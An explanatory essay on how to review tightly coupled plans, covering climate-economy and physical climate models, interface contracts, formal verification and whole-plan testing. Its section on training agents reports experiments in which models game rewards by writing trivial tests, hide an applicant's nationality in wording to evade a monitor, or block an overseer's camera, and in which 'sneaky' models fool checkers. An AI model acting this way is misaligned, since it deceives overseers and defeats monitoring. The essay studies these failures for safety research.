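- Some problems are beyond such models altogether. When nobody can list the possible outcomes or their probabilities, or when a catastrophe is bad and likely enough, expected well-being may have no defined value to maximise.
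- Modellers have made progress on damages, costs and inequality within a generation, but not enough for their results to carry weight in policy.
- Most models assume that carbon emissions are the only thing markets get wrong. Adding other failures, such as those in innovation, would require very different models.

The last criticism applies the theory of the second best. A carbon price that is ideal in an otherwise perfect economy may be wrong in one with many other faults.

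Stern and colleagues add that the results are extremely sensitive to how modellers specify the equations. Politicians can exploit this. In 2016, the US government's estimate for 2030 was about $50 a tonne, and the first Trump administration used variants of the same kind of model to arrive at $8. Stern and colleagues favour a "guardrail" over a calculated optimum. Governments would choose a limit on warming that avoids the most extreme risks, check that they can afford it, and look for the best way to stay within it.

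Defenders of the models accept many of these faults. Their main arguments, as Pindyck lists them, are that every model simplifies and that climate policy especially needs a model because so many variables affect each other. They add that experts who give an opinion without a model are using an implicit one, which others can't inspect. Pindyck expects John Weyant, who directed Stanford's Energy Modeling Forum, to find his verdict too harsh. Weyant had long argued that people should use energy models more for insights than for numbers. Barrage and Nordhaus similarly say that a small model can be more useful than a detailed one for questions about trade-offs over time, and that it lets researchers study many uncertainties together.

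Barrage and Nordhaus also point out that several models give similar social costs of carbon when they use the same discount rate. This agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the models are independent. DICE and the model by Rennert and colleagues both contain versions of FaIR, a simple climate model, so some of their errors may be correlated.

The defenders' argument about interactions is stronger. Without a joined calculation, nobody would know that a steeper damage curve matters far more at a low discount rate. This sensitivity may come from the problem itself and not just from the model. It is a good reason to distrust any single price, but Pindyck's preferred alternative, expert opinion with simple models, would not remove it.

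Some decisions are also less sensitive than the price. In DICE, the gain over current policy is $120 trillion for the optimal policy and $107 trillion for keeping warming below 2°C. A government that chose the 2°C limit would therefore get about 90% of the optimal policy's benefit, even under Barrage and Nordhaus's own assumptions.

### Specialists for every module

The National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017) proposed that the US government estimate the social cost of carbon by dividing the calculation into modules and drawing on experts from the relevant disciplines for each. This is the closest thing to a real trial of component review on a coupled model.

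Feedstuffs' *Social cost of carbon process needs strengthening* describes the four modules. The socioeconomic module projects population, output and emissions, and supplies data to the other three. The climate module turns emissions into temperatures, the damages module turns temperatures into dollars, and the discounting module turns future dollars into present ones.

The main path runs in one direction, whereas DICE has a loop. The National Academies compared three models the government already used and found that damages affected later income in only one, and didn't affect projected emissions in any. The committee discussed how the new framework could include feedbacks between modules, and advised the government to add those that research showed to be significant. But researchers usually need a joined model to find out whether a feedback is significant.

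For example, suppose warming reduces economic growth by 0.1 percentage points a year. After a century, output is about 10% lower than the socioeconomic specialists projected, and emissions are lower too. The discount rate depends on growth, so it also falls, and future losses count for more. One finding about damages would therefore change the other three modules.

Rennert and colleagues built a model called GIVE (Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator) to follow the committee's near-term advice. GIVE estimates the social cost of carbon at $185 a tonne, with a range of $44 to $413. Specialist review improved the parts. The older models relied on damage studies from several decades ago, and their climate equations responded too slowly to changes in greenhouse gases.

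GIVE also connects its modules better. The US government had used a fixed discount rate, regardless of whether future people would be rich or poor. In GIVE, the rate depends on economic growth in each of 10,000 simulated futures. Experts who forecast emissions also had to state how their forecasts depended on growth, so that the model wouldn't combine high growth with emissions forecast for low growth. These links serve as interface conditions that keep the modules' assumptions consistent with each other.

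Other links are missing. Emissions come from projections made in advance, so heavy damage in a simulated future doesn't reduce later emissions. GIVE also calculates four kinds of harm separately and adds them up: $90 for deaths from heat and cold, $84 for agriculture, $9 for energy use and $2 for rising seas. The total doesn't include the extra deaths if a failed harvest made a heatwave deadlier.

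Rennert and colleagues start with an estimate of $44 from an older version of DICE. New climate and socioeconomic modules and a 3% discount rate raise it to $59, new damage functions raise it to $80, and a 2% discount rate raises it to $185. They attribute $105 of the increase to the lower discount rate, but this figure depends on changing the rate last. The last two steps can be reversed using another of their tests, in which the old damage function and a 2% rate give an estimate 18% below $185, or about $152.

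| Damage functions | 3% discount rate | 2% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Older DICE | $59 | about $152 |
| GIVE | $80 | $185 |

Starting from $59, the new damage functions alone add $21, the lower rate alone adds about $93, and the two together add $126. The interaction is therefore about $12, far less than the $589 in the simplified calculation. GIVE's damages for deaths and energy rise in a straight line with temperature, and those for agriculture follow a few joined straight lines, so the curves do not turn steep at the temperatures of the distant future. Its projections also make extreme warming less likely, because emissions in the middle projection fall to about 40% of today's level by 2100.

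Reviewing modules separately may therefore work quite well for GIVE as it stands. But specialists who approve a straight line for damages are also deciding how strongly the modules interact, perhaps without realising it. If they replaced the line with a curve like Weitzman's, a verdict on the discount rate based on the straight line would no longer hold.

Experts seem to think that published models miss something of this kind. In a survey by Moore and colleagues, they said published estimates were too low, partly because researchers had tried too few variations in model structure. After adjusting for this, Moore and colleagues arrived at a mean of $284 a tonne, with a range from $32 to $874.

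### How one country's data reached the global estimate

In 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published "The economic commitment of climate change" in *Nature*. They estimated how past changes in temperature and rainfall had affected economic growth in more than 1,600 regions, and applied the result to future warming. They projected that world income would be 19% lower by mid-century than it would be without further climate change, and 62% lower by 2100 if emissions stayed high.

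Researchers at Stanford traced much of the later loss to faulty figures for Uzbekistan. According to Particle.news' *Nature Retracts Influential Climate‑Economy Study Over Major Data, Method Flaws*, recalculation lowered the projected loss in 2100 from about 62% to roughly 23%.

One country could have such a large effect because the study estimated a shared relationship between climate and growth from all regions together. Implausible jumps in Uzbekistan's recorded output changed that estimate, which the researchers applied everywhere. Small differences in yearly growth also compound, which helps explain why the error was so much larger by 2100.

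Another critique concerned the study's stated uncertainty range, which was too narrow. Neighbouring regions often have the same hot year and the same recession, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated regions would. Kotz and colleagues hadn't allowed enough for this.

By then, other institutions had adopted the results. Central Asia Climate Portal's *Global climate study found faulty due to distorted data on Uzbekistan* reports that the World Bank and the US government used the forecasts. A network of central banks and financial supervisors had also built the study's damage function into the scenarios it publishes for testing banks. Users of those scenarios had no obvious reason to check Uzbekistan's provincial accounts.

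*Nature* published the critiques in August 2025, and the study's authors retracted it in December. According to the retraction notice, quoted by Retraction Watch, they acknowledged that the changes were too substantial for a correction. In a statement from PIK (2025), they broadly accepted the criticisms but stood by their main conclusions, including that the damage outweighs the cost of ambitious climate policy. Their revised mid-century estimate is 17%, down from 19%. They changed both the data and the method, so this small difference doesn't show how much the data error alone mattered.

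The failure began with a faulty component, which an economist who knew Uzbekistan could have found without understanding the rest of the study. In that respect, the case supports component review. But measuring how much the error mattered required repeating the whole calculation without Uzbekistan. The final result was also a warning sign, because the losses were three times as high as previous estimates, as Fergana News notes.

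### When physical models drift

Physical climate models simulate winds, ocean currents, clouds and ice on a grid that covers the globe. Unlike climate-economy models, they contain no prices or welfare. Most of their equations come from physics, and scientists can compare each part with measurements from satellites, weather stations and ocean floats. Pindyck's complaint about missing evidence therefore applies much less to them, so it is easier to see the difficulties that come from joining the parts.

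Early climate models that coupled the atmosphere and the ocean had a serious flaw. Scientists usually developed the two parts separately, running the atmosphere model over observed sea temperatures and the ocean model under observed winds and weather. Each model could look realistic because measurements took the place of the other. Once scientists joined the two, errors in the heat and fresh water crossing the sea surface could build up, and the simulated climate drifted away from the real one even when greenhouse gases stayed constant.

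Many modellers stopped the drift with flux corrections, which are artificial amounts of heat and fresh water added at each point of the sea surface. In some places these corrections were many times larger than the roughly 4 watts per square metre that doubling carbon dioxide adds. They also made a realistic present-day climate much weaker evidence for the model, because modellers had chosen the corrections to produce it. Better models of the atmosphere and ocean eventually removed the need for flux corrections. By the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's fourth assessment in 2007, most of the coupled models no longer used them.

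The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that joining modules creates a more lasting problem. The modules of a climate model exchange results at every time step, so the behaviour of each depends on all the others. Programmers also add makeshift fixes to make them work together. Scientists may therefore be unable to tell which module is responsible when the model gets rainfall right or wrong. Lenhard and Winsberg called this a form of holism, meaning that evidence tests the model only as a whole.

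In 2018, Lenhard described how tuning makes a model's modules less separate. Clouds are too small for the model's grid to capture, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas and adjust some of the numbers in those formulas until the whole model behaves realistically.

Suppose a model's sea ice reflects too little sunlight, by a global average of 2 watts per square metre. Its developers adjust the clouds to reflect 2 watts too much, and the total is correct. If an ice specialist later fixes the ice, the modelled planet becomes too cold. Someone who compared the two versions would blame the corrected ice, although the remaining error is in the clouds. An AI system that adjusts one step of a plan until the whole plan passes a simulation could create the same hidden dependence, and a reviewer who later corrected another step would break the plan.

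Ryan O'Loughlin, a philosopher of science, thinks this view underrates what climate scientists know about their models. In a 2023 paper on model comparisons, he collected cases in which scientists did trace an error to its source. They used physics to work out which process could cause a particular pattern of error, or used statistics to reduce many differences between models to a few. He sees these successes as evidence of a working understanding that scientists may find hard to put into words.

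O'Loughlin thinks such diagnosis is difficult, more because of the comparisons between models than because of the complexity of any one model. A comparison may include dozens of models, some of them related, and scientists often know little about the models that other laboratories built. He suggests that they compile a shared record of known errors and their causes, though he expects that to be hard as well.

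## Can a plan be rewritten so that its parts can be checked separately?

Climate scientists often have to work out after the fact how their models' modules affect each other. While an AI system is still drafting a plan, people can ask it to write down the dependencies, or remove them, before anyone reviews the plan. The most developed methods for this come from software engineering.

### Needs and promises

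Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way to draw conclusions about a whole system from separate checks of its parts. Each part has a contract, which *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) defines as an assumption that restricts the part's surroundings and a guarantee that restricts the part itself. A part keeps its contract if its guarantee holds whenever its assumption does. An interface condition is such a contract written in plain words.

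One reviewer can then check each part against its contract without looking at the other parts. Somebody also has to check the contracts against each other. Let *E* stand for the known facts about the surroundings, and *A*<sub>i</sub> and *G*<sub>i</sub> for what part *i* needs and promises. The argument works if someone can number the parts so that, for each one,

*E* and *G*<sub>1</sub> and … and *G*<sub>i−1</sub> together imply *A*<sub>i</sub>

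Every need is then met by the surroundings or by an earlier part's promise, so all the promises hold. The last step is to show that the promises together make the plan safe. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) calls a set of components incompatible if, whatever the surroundings do, at least one component's assumption fails.

The grid plan could have these contracts:

| Part | What it needs | What it promises |
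|---|---|---|
| D: build the battery | nothing from the other parts | 130 MW for the whole winter peak |
| A: close the plant | the battery has delivered 130 MW in tests | to remove at most 120 MW |
| B: install heat pumps | 100 MW of the existing margin | to add at most 100 MW to the peak |
| C: export power | 50 MW of the existing margin | to export at most 50 MW at the peak |

The existing margin of 150 MW covers the heat pumps and the exports exactly, and the battery covers the plant. The four parts can go ahead in 24 different orders. The contracts allow the 12 in which the battery comes before the closure, and the grid never runs short in any of them. The trader can now approve the export contract without knowing about the battery. The contracts are slightly too strict, since they forbid closing the plant on its own, which would be safe.

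The numbering matters because it rules out circular guarantees. Suppose the battery has to stand on the plant's site. The plant then can't close until the battery is in place, which can't happen until the plant closes. Both contracts are technically satisfied, because neither part's requirements are ever met, but the plan can never start. A more dangerous case is a pair of controllers, each guaranteed to keep the voltage within limits as long as the other does. If both fail at once, neither has violated its contract. Engineers can fix this by having each contract guarantee that its controller will stay within limits for the next second if the other has done so until now. If both controllers start within limits and meet these contracts, they will stay within limits.

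Contracts also don't enforce themselves, as the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter showed.

### Which parts belong together?

Some dependency loops remain however the parts are numbered. A design structure matrix shows where they are. It is a square table that lists the same parts in its rows and columns, with a mark wherever the part in the row depends on the part in the column.

Suppose the battery project involves six decisions, which the AI system lists in this order:

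| | Size | Software | Training | Spacing | Schedule | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Size** | – | | | × | | |
| **Software** | | – | | | × | |
| **Training** | | × | – | | | |
| **Spacing** | | | | – | | × |
| **Schedule** | × | × | | | – | |
| **Site** | × | | | | | – |

The site has to be big enough for the battery. The fire-safety spacing between units depends on what is next to the site, and it limits how large the battery can be. The charging schedule depends on the battery's size and on what the control software allows, and the software has to carry out the schedule. Staff train on the software.

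Putting the same seven marks in a different order makes the structure visible:

| | Size | Site | Spacing | Schedule | Software | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Size** | – | | ● | | | |
| **Site** | ● | – | | | | |
| **Spacing** | | ● | – | | | |
| **Schedule** | ○ | | | – | ● | |
| **Software** | | | | ● | – | |
| **Training** | | | | | ○ | – |

The filled circles form two loops, one of size, site and spacing and the other of schedule and software. One reviewer or team should judge each loop as a unit. The empty circles mark only dependencies on earlier decisions, so the people reviewing the schedule can take the battery's size as settled. Two parts belong in the same group if each depends on the other, directly or through other parts. A computer can find these groups quickly, even among thousands of parts.

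Reordering can't help when every part depends on every other. In the original grid plan, all four parts draw on one margin, so its matrix would have a mark in all twelve places. The contracts give the heat pumps and the exports fixed shares of the margin, which leaves only one mark, for the closure's dependence on the battery. Because a mark doesn't show how strong a dependence is, the matrix can show who should talk to whom but can't replace the arithmetic.

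### Reading a few bits of a proof

Even with good contracts, somebody still has to read every part. The strongest theoretical case for checking less comes from the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem in complexity theory. It shows that anyone with a formal proof can rewrite it so that a checker needs to read only a few randomly chosen bits, and the number of bits stays the same however long the proof is. If the statement has no valid proof, the checker will reject any supposed proof with 99% probability.

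One bad step can invalidate a long proof. If an obfuscated argument has 1,024 steps and one flaw, a checker who reads ten random steps has about a 1% chance of finding the flaw.

A reviewer can check sums of many steps. Each valid step counts as 0 and each invalid step as 1. The reviewer tosses a coin for every step and adds up the numbers for the steps that come up heads. If all the steps are valid, the total is zero. If any are invalid, the total is odd with a probability of exactly 50%, no matter how many there are or where they are. With seven totals, each using new coin tosses, at least one will be odd more than 99% of the time if the plan has a flaw.

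In the simplest version of the method, the rewritten proof lists the sum of every possible selection of the original proof's bits. The checker uses the coin tosses to work out which sums to read, and reads a few others to check that the list is consistent. This list would be too long to write out in practice, so the full theorem uses more compact codes.

The theorem therefore makes local checking possible by spreading every flaw across the whole rewritten proof, so that a checker can find it almost anywhere. A contract makes local checking possible in the opposite way, by limiting how far a problem in one part can spread.

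None of this applies directly to a sentence such as "the plan is safe", because the theorem requires a fixed rule by which a computer could decide whether each step is valid. Somebody would have to state in those terms what the grid plan must achieve, for example that supply at least equals demand in every hour of the winter, and list the facts that a proof may use. The proof could show that a 10 MW surplus follows from a 130 MW battery, but not that the battery will deliver 130 MW. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, which discusses a language for modelling software, Wayne (2026) writes that people need a property before they can verify one.

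### What machine-checked proofs cover

A computer can usually check an entire formal proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this could replace human review of AI-written code. However many faulty proofs an AI system produces, a small, trusted program called a proof checker will reject them.

Writing such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many inputs to see if it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs that the compiled program exits normally on every input under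 64 MB. The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof in total, with around 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions.

These proofs help with tightly coupled software because each covers a complete compiled program. If two functions could combine to crash the program, the proof would fail, so no one has to read the 600,000 lines or think of the combination in advance.

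But the proofs only rule out crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave, usually without triggering an error. A library proven not to crash could still return a wrong answer.

The proofs also assume a simulated RISC-V processor that runs one thread at a time. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's remark that most people run these libraries on other processors and link them to a different standard library. Leip's team proved a result for a program on the more common x86 processors, but that result also assumes one specific processor and no outside interference. These assumptions are interface conditions between the proof and the computer. A user whose computer doesn't meet them is in much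 the same position as the engineers who reused Ariane 4's software.

Work on cryptography has similar boundaries. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's agents verified the core protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions. The proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026). Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of how developers advertise such work, describes a formally verified library that produced wrong outputs because of a bug in an internal component. Bhargavan, a developer in this field, says in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that he has learned to state precisely what he has verified, against which specification and on what assumptions.

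A proof can also be valid but useless. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe an AI system that had to translate the false claim "if 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51" into formal language. The right answer is 45. The system made *x* a whole number, and since no whole number satisfies 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, the false claim became provable. A contract whose needs are never met can likewise be valid without guaranteeing anything.

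This may be common when AI systems also write the specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used another team's method to have Claude Opus 4.7 write verified solutions to simple programming problems. The checker accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones contained no formal statement of what the result should be. Only 1.9% were tied to a separate specification, though some of the others may have had adequate specifications of their own. Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that requires such a tie, but 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

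Keles (2026) concludes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should stop saying "formally verified software" and instead name the properties that have been proved. For plan review, this means that when there is a proof, the reviewer checks the statement of what the plan must do instead of the plan itself. This is much less work if the statement is short, but for a plan to reorganise a hospital, writing the statement might be harder than reviewing the plan.

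### Training agents to take steps people understand

Another approach is to change the agent that writes the plan. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It targets strategies that earn an undeserved reward only when at least two steps are combined. Because the reward depends on how the steps interact, an overseer who judges single steps can easily miss the problem.

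Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches an agent to choose the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards

An early step that earns nothing can therefore become attractive because it sets up a later one. MONA replaces the second term:

reward now + the overseer's approval of this step

The overseer bases approval of a step on how useful it looks for the future, without seeing how things turn out. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer.

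Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three small experiments. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests even if they didn't cover the task. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which made the code trivial. With MONA, it earned less reward but did better on separate, thorough tests.

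In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant as having "a very low debt-to-income ratio" and an English one with identical finances as having "very little disposable income". The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

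In the last experiment, a simple game, an agent had to push one block into a hole in view of a camera. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera and push in two blocks, while the MONA agent pushed in one.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In the loan experiment, when the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used its score as the approval, the agent went back to hiding the nationality in its summaries.

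MONA may make an agent perform worse, which Farquhar and colleagues illustrate with a game of Go. In 2016, the AI system AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never learn to play it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because the harm those systems could do is limited.

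The overseer's foresight matters a great deal for a coupled plan. An overseer who judged the battery by today's grid would disapprove of it, and training would teach the agent to leave it out. The agent could explain what each step is for, but this also gives it a chance to win approval with a misleading explanation. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step the largest unit that an overseer can judge accurately, which for the battery project might mean treating size, site and spacing as one step. MONA does not prevent accidental conflicts. The plant closure and the heat pumps conflict even if no training ever rewarded an agent for combining them.

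Models can also be trained to write answers that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained small models to recognise correct solutions, "helpful" models to write correct solutions that the small models accepted, and "sneaky" models to write wrong ones that fooled them. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful models' solutions but less accurate at checking the sneaky ones'. Clear writing therefore helps a reviewer only if the author is trying to be right, and a plan isn't safer just because it is easy to follow. Prover-estimator debate, a later scheme, instead rewards an honest debater for finding an argument that small errors can't overturn.

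### The price of separability

The simplest way to make the grid plan separable is to build the battery first. The margin then rises to 280 MW, and the other three proposals can go ahead in any order or combination. Specialists who review each one alone will be right to approve it. But the operator has to pay for the battery before knowing whether anyone will agree to close the plant. If no one does, the battery will have been a needless cost, as its reviewer said.

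Fixed shares of the margin also waste capacity. Suppose the neighbouring grid needs its 50 MW only at noon, when demand is well below the peak, while the heat pumps need their 100 MW in the evening. The contracts still set aside 150 MW, although 100 MW would cover both. Reviewers who looked at the two together would see that the other 50 MW could be used for something else.

Separate safety buffers can also add up to more than the plan needs. If each of the four changes to the margin has a standard deviation of 10 MW and the errors are independent, their total has a standard deviation of 20 MW. Four reviewers who each hold back one standard deviation will together reserve 40 MW, twice as much as a single reviewer who holds back one standard deviation of the total. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the total could have a standard deviation of 40 MW, in which case the separate buffers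 would reserve no more than the single reviewer would.

A larger risk is a dependence that nobody wrote down. The grid plan's contracts wrongly list the battery as needing nothing from the other parts. It has to recharge overnight, and heat pumps run through the coldest nights. If the heat pumps leave too little spare power, the battery will start the next day's peak partly empty, even though it delivered 130 MW in tests. The grid might also need the old plant to restart it after a blackout, a service that the winter margin doesn't include. One more line in a contract would cover either dependence, but somebody has to think of it first.

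## How can a coupled plan be evaluated as a whole?

Interface conditions protect a plan only against dependencies that someone has thought of. Finding the others requires whole-plan evaluation, which means testing the parts together through simulation, comparison or staged execution. The steps below could form one procedure.

| Step | What it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trace how the plan could cause a loss | Dependences missing from the written plan | Several specialists' time |
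| Vary uncertain figures together | Errors that do harm only in combination | A model of the whole plan and thousands of runs |
| Run selected combinations of parts | Conflicts and missing safeguards | A model and a clear test of success |
| Compare with rival plans and past cases | Assumptions that the author never questioned | Extra plans and data on old ones |
| Carry out the plan in stages | Mistakes in the model itself | Delay, and paying for old and new equipment together |
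| Check the reviewers | Approval without understanding | Time from auditors and staff |

Engineers, statisticians and climate modellers have used most of these methods separately for years. The combined procedure is a proposal that nobody has tested on AI-generated plans, and some steps may not be worth the effort.

Evaluating a plan as a whole would be wasteful if the plan were separable. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives four conditions for safely analysing a system in parts. The parts must operate independently, behave the same alone as in the whole, and have no feedback loops or other indirect effects on each other, and people must be able to examine their interactions in pairs. The grid plan breaks at least two of these conditions, because the battery is useless alone but essential to the plan, and because checking pairs gives the wrong answer.

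### Start from the losses

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a hazard analysis that begins with the losses people want to avoid and works back to the decisions that could cause them. On the grid plan, its four steps would go roughly as follows:

1. The analysts name the losses, such as people without heating or light in winter. They then name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Here the hazard is that demand exceeds supply. Turning it round gives a safety constraint, that supply must meet demand in every hour.
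2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and how they learn the results. The grid operator controls the plant, the battery and the exports, and relies on a demand forecast and a reading of the battery's charge. A separate agency approves heat pumps.
3. They look for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances. The operator might close the plant before the battery is ready, start the battery so early that it runs out before the peak ends, or keep exporting when nothing is left to spare. The agency might keep approving heat pumps after their load reaches 100 MW.
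4. They work out why someone might take each unsafe action, or why a safe action might not have its intended effect.

Leveson and Thomas warn against defining hazards in terms of a component. "Battery failure" is a possible cause of a shortage, and analysts who started from it could overlook shortages that occur while the battery is working properly.

In the last step, the analysts could find the dependence that the grid plan's contracts left out. Suppose the operator orders the battery to discharge and gets too little power. The heat pumps may have run all night and left too little electricity to recharge it. Or the control room may show the battery's rated 130 MW instead of its actual charge, so the operator believes the power is there. Thomas (2024) illustrates this kind of false belief with a lander that crashes in the same way as Mars Polar Lander.

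Whether analysts find a flaw depends largely on where they draw the system's boundary. In one of the handbook's examples, a car rental company fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took these cars on ferries in Washington state, the ships' motion set off the devices, and nobody could drive the cars ashore. An analyst who considered only the car and the thief would have missed this problem.

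Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older hazard analyses, STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. In some cases, only STPA identified the cause of a real accident that the analysts hadn't been told about. These strong claims come from the method's developers, and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for some of the comparisons. STPA's success also depends on the analysts' imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly because beginners can get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

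### Vary several figures at once

A simulation can test whether the whole plan meets the safety constraint. If every figure in the grid plan is exact, the grid has 10 MW to spare. If the heat pumps use 5% more power than planned, it has 5 MW to spare, and if the battery delivers 5% less, it has 3.5 MW. If both happen, the grid is 1.5 MW short. A reviewer who varied one figure at a time would correctly find that the plan survives a 5% error in either, but would miss the shortfall when both are wrong.

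Modellers often vary one input at a time, and *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) gives a geometric argument against the practice. Imagine that each input can vary over a range, so that two inputs form a square, three form a cube and ten form a ten-dimensional cube. Someone who starts at the centre and moves one input at a time never leaves the largest ball that fits inside. That ball fills 79% of the square and 52% of the cube, but only

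π<sup>5</sup>/(5! × 2<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 0.25%

of the ten-dimensional cube. Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in such methods, says that the usual analysis therefore leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. Even this is generous, because the tested points lie on a few lines through the ball.

The alternative is to vary all the inputs together and measure how much each one matters. Sobol indices do this by dividing up the variance of the result *Y*. The first-order index of an input *X*<sub>i</sub> is the share of the variance that the input explains alone:

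*S*<sub>i</sub> = Var(E[*Y* | *X*<sub>i</sub>]) / Var(*Y*)

The total index *T*<sub>i</sub> adds the effects of all the input's interactions with other inputs to *S*<sub>i</sub>. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) treats the difference *T*<sub>i</sub> − *S*<sub>i</sub> as a measure of how much an input interacts with the others.

Suppose the heat pumps and the battery each have an even chance of being 5% worse than planned, independently of each other. The shortage is then 1.5 MW in one case out of four and zero in the others. The heat pumps alone account for a third of its variance, the battery alone for another third, and their interaction for the rest. Each input therefore has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3. If the analyst measures the margin instead of the shortage, each input's first-order and total indices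 are equal, because the margin is a simple sum. They are 0.37 for the heat pumps and 0.63 for the battery. An analyst should therefore calculate the indices for the outcome that matters to people.

A model with *d* inputs has 2<sup>*d*</sup> − 1 indices, one for every possible group of inputs. According to *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012), practitioners rarely estimate interactions of more than two inputs and use the total index to account for the rest. The total index takes less computation, but *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) notes that it doesn't measure any individual interaction. A common method for estimating the first-order and total indices takes *N*(*d* + 2) model runs for *N* samples, or 7,000 runs for five inputs and 1,000 samples.

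To save time, some analysts first vary one input at a time and drop those that seem to have no effect. *Scaling Analysis in a Multi-Energy System* (2024) recommends this for energy models. This would be a mistake on the example grid, because neither 5% error causes a shortage alone, so the analyst would drop both inputs before the full analysis.

Standard Sobol indices also assume that the inputs vary independently. Cold weather could increase the heat pumps' load and leave the battery partly empty on the same night. If each problem occurs on 10% of winter peaks, independence implies that both occur together and cause a shortage on 1% of them, but a shared cause could raise that to 10%. The analyst should therefore simulate cold nights and let the weather change both the load and the battery's charge.

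The mathematics here is well established, but the results for a plan are only as good as the model. If the model leaves out overnight recharging, all 7,000 runs will leave it out too.

### Choose which combinations to run

People may also want to know what happens if whole parts of the plan are late, fail or never start. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, but software testers have found that they can often learn a great deal from a few well-chosen runs.

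In 1999, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began studying how many conditions must coincide to trigger a software failure. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) collects results for six kinds of software. The table shows the percentage of failures that needed no more than the given number of conditions.

| Software | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors |
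|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

Testing one factor at a time would have missed most of the failures in three of these systems, and testing pairs would have missed between 3% and 47%. No failure needed more than six factors to trigger it. Kuhn and colleagues call the data suggestive but not conclusive. Researchers had planted the errors in the collision-avoidance software.

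The figures may not apply to plans. All four parts of the grid plan draw on one margin, so a plan with 20 such parts might not fail until ten of them draw on it at once. Kuhn and colleagues also suggest that testing and use remove simple faults first, leaving those that take several factors to trigger. If so, the faults that remain after component review should mostly be interactions. The medical devices don't fit this explanation well, since a single factor triggered 66% of their failures even though they were already on the market.

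A covering array is a list of runs that includes every combination of settings for any two factors, or any three or more, at least once. Five runs cover every pair of proposals on the example grid:

| A: close plant | B: heat pumps | C: export | D: battery | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | 150 MW |
| no | yes | yes | yes | 130 MW |
| yes | no | yes | yes | 110 MW |
| yes | yes | no | yes | 60 MW |
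| yes | yes | yes | no | −120 MW |

For any two proposals, the table includes runs with both, with neither, and with each without the other. The last run shows the shortage. The full plan isn't among the five runs, so a reviewer has to add it. Comparing its 10 MW surplus with the shortage in the last run shows the battery's purpose.

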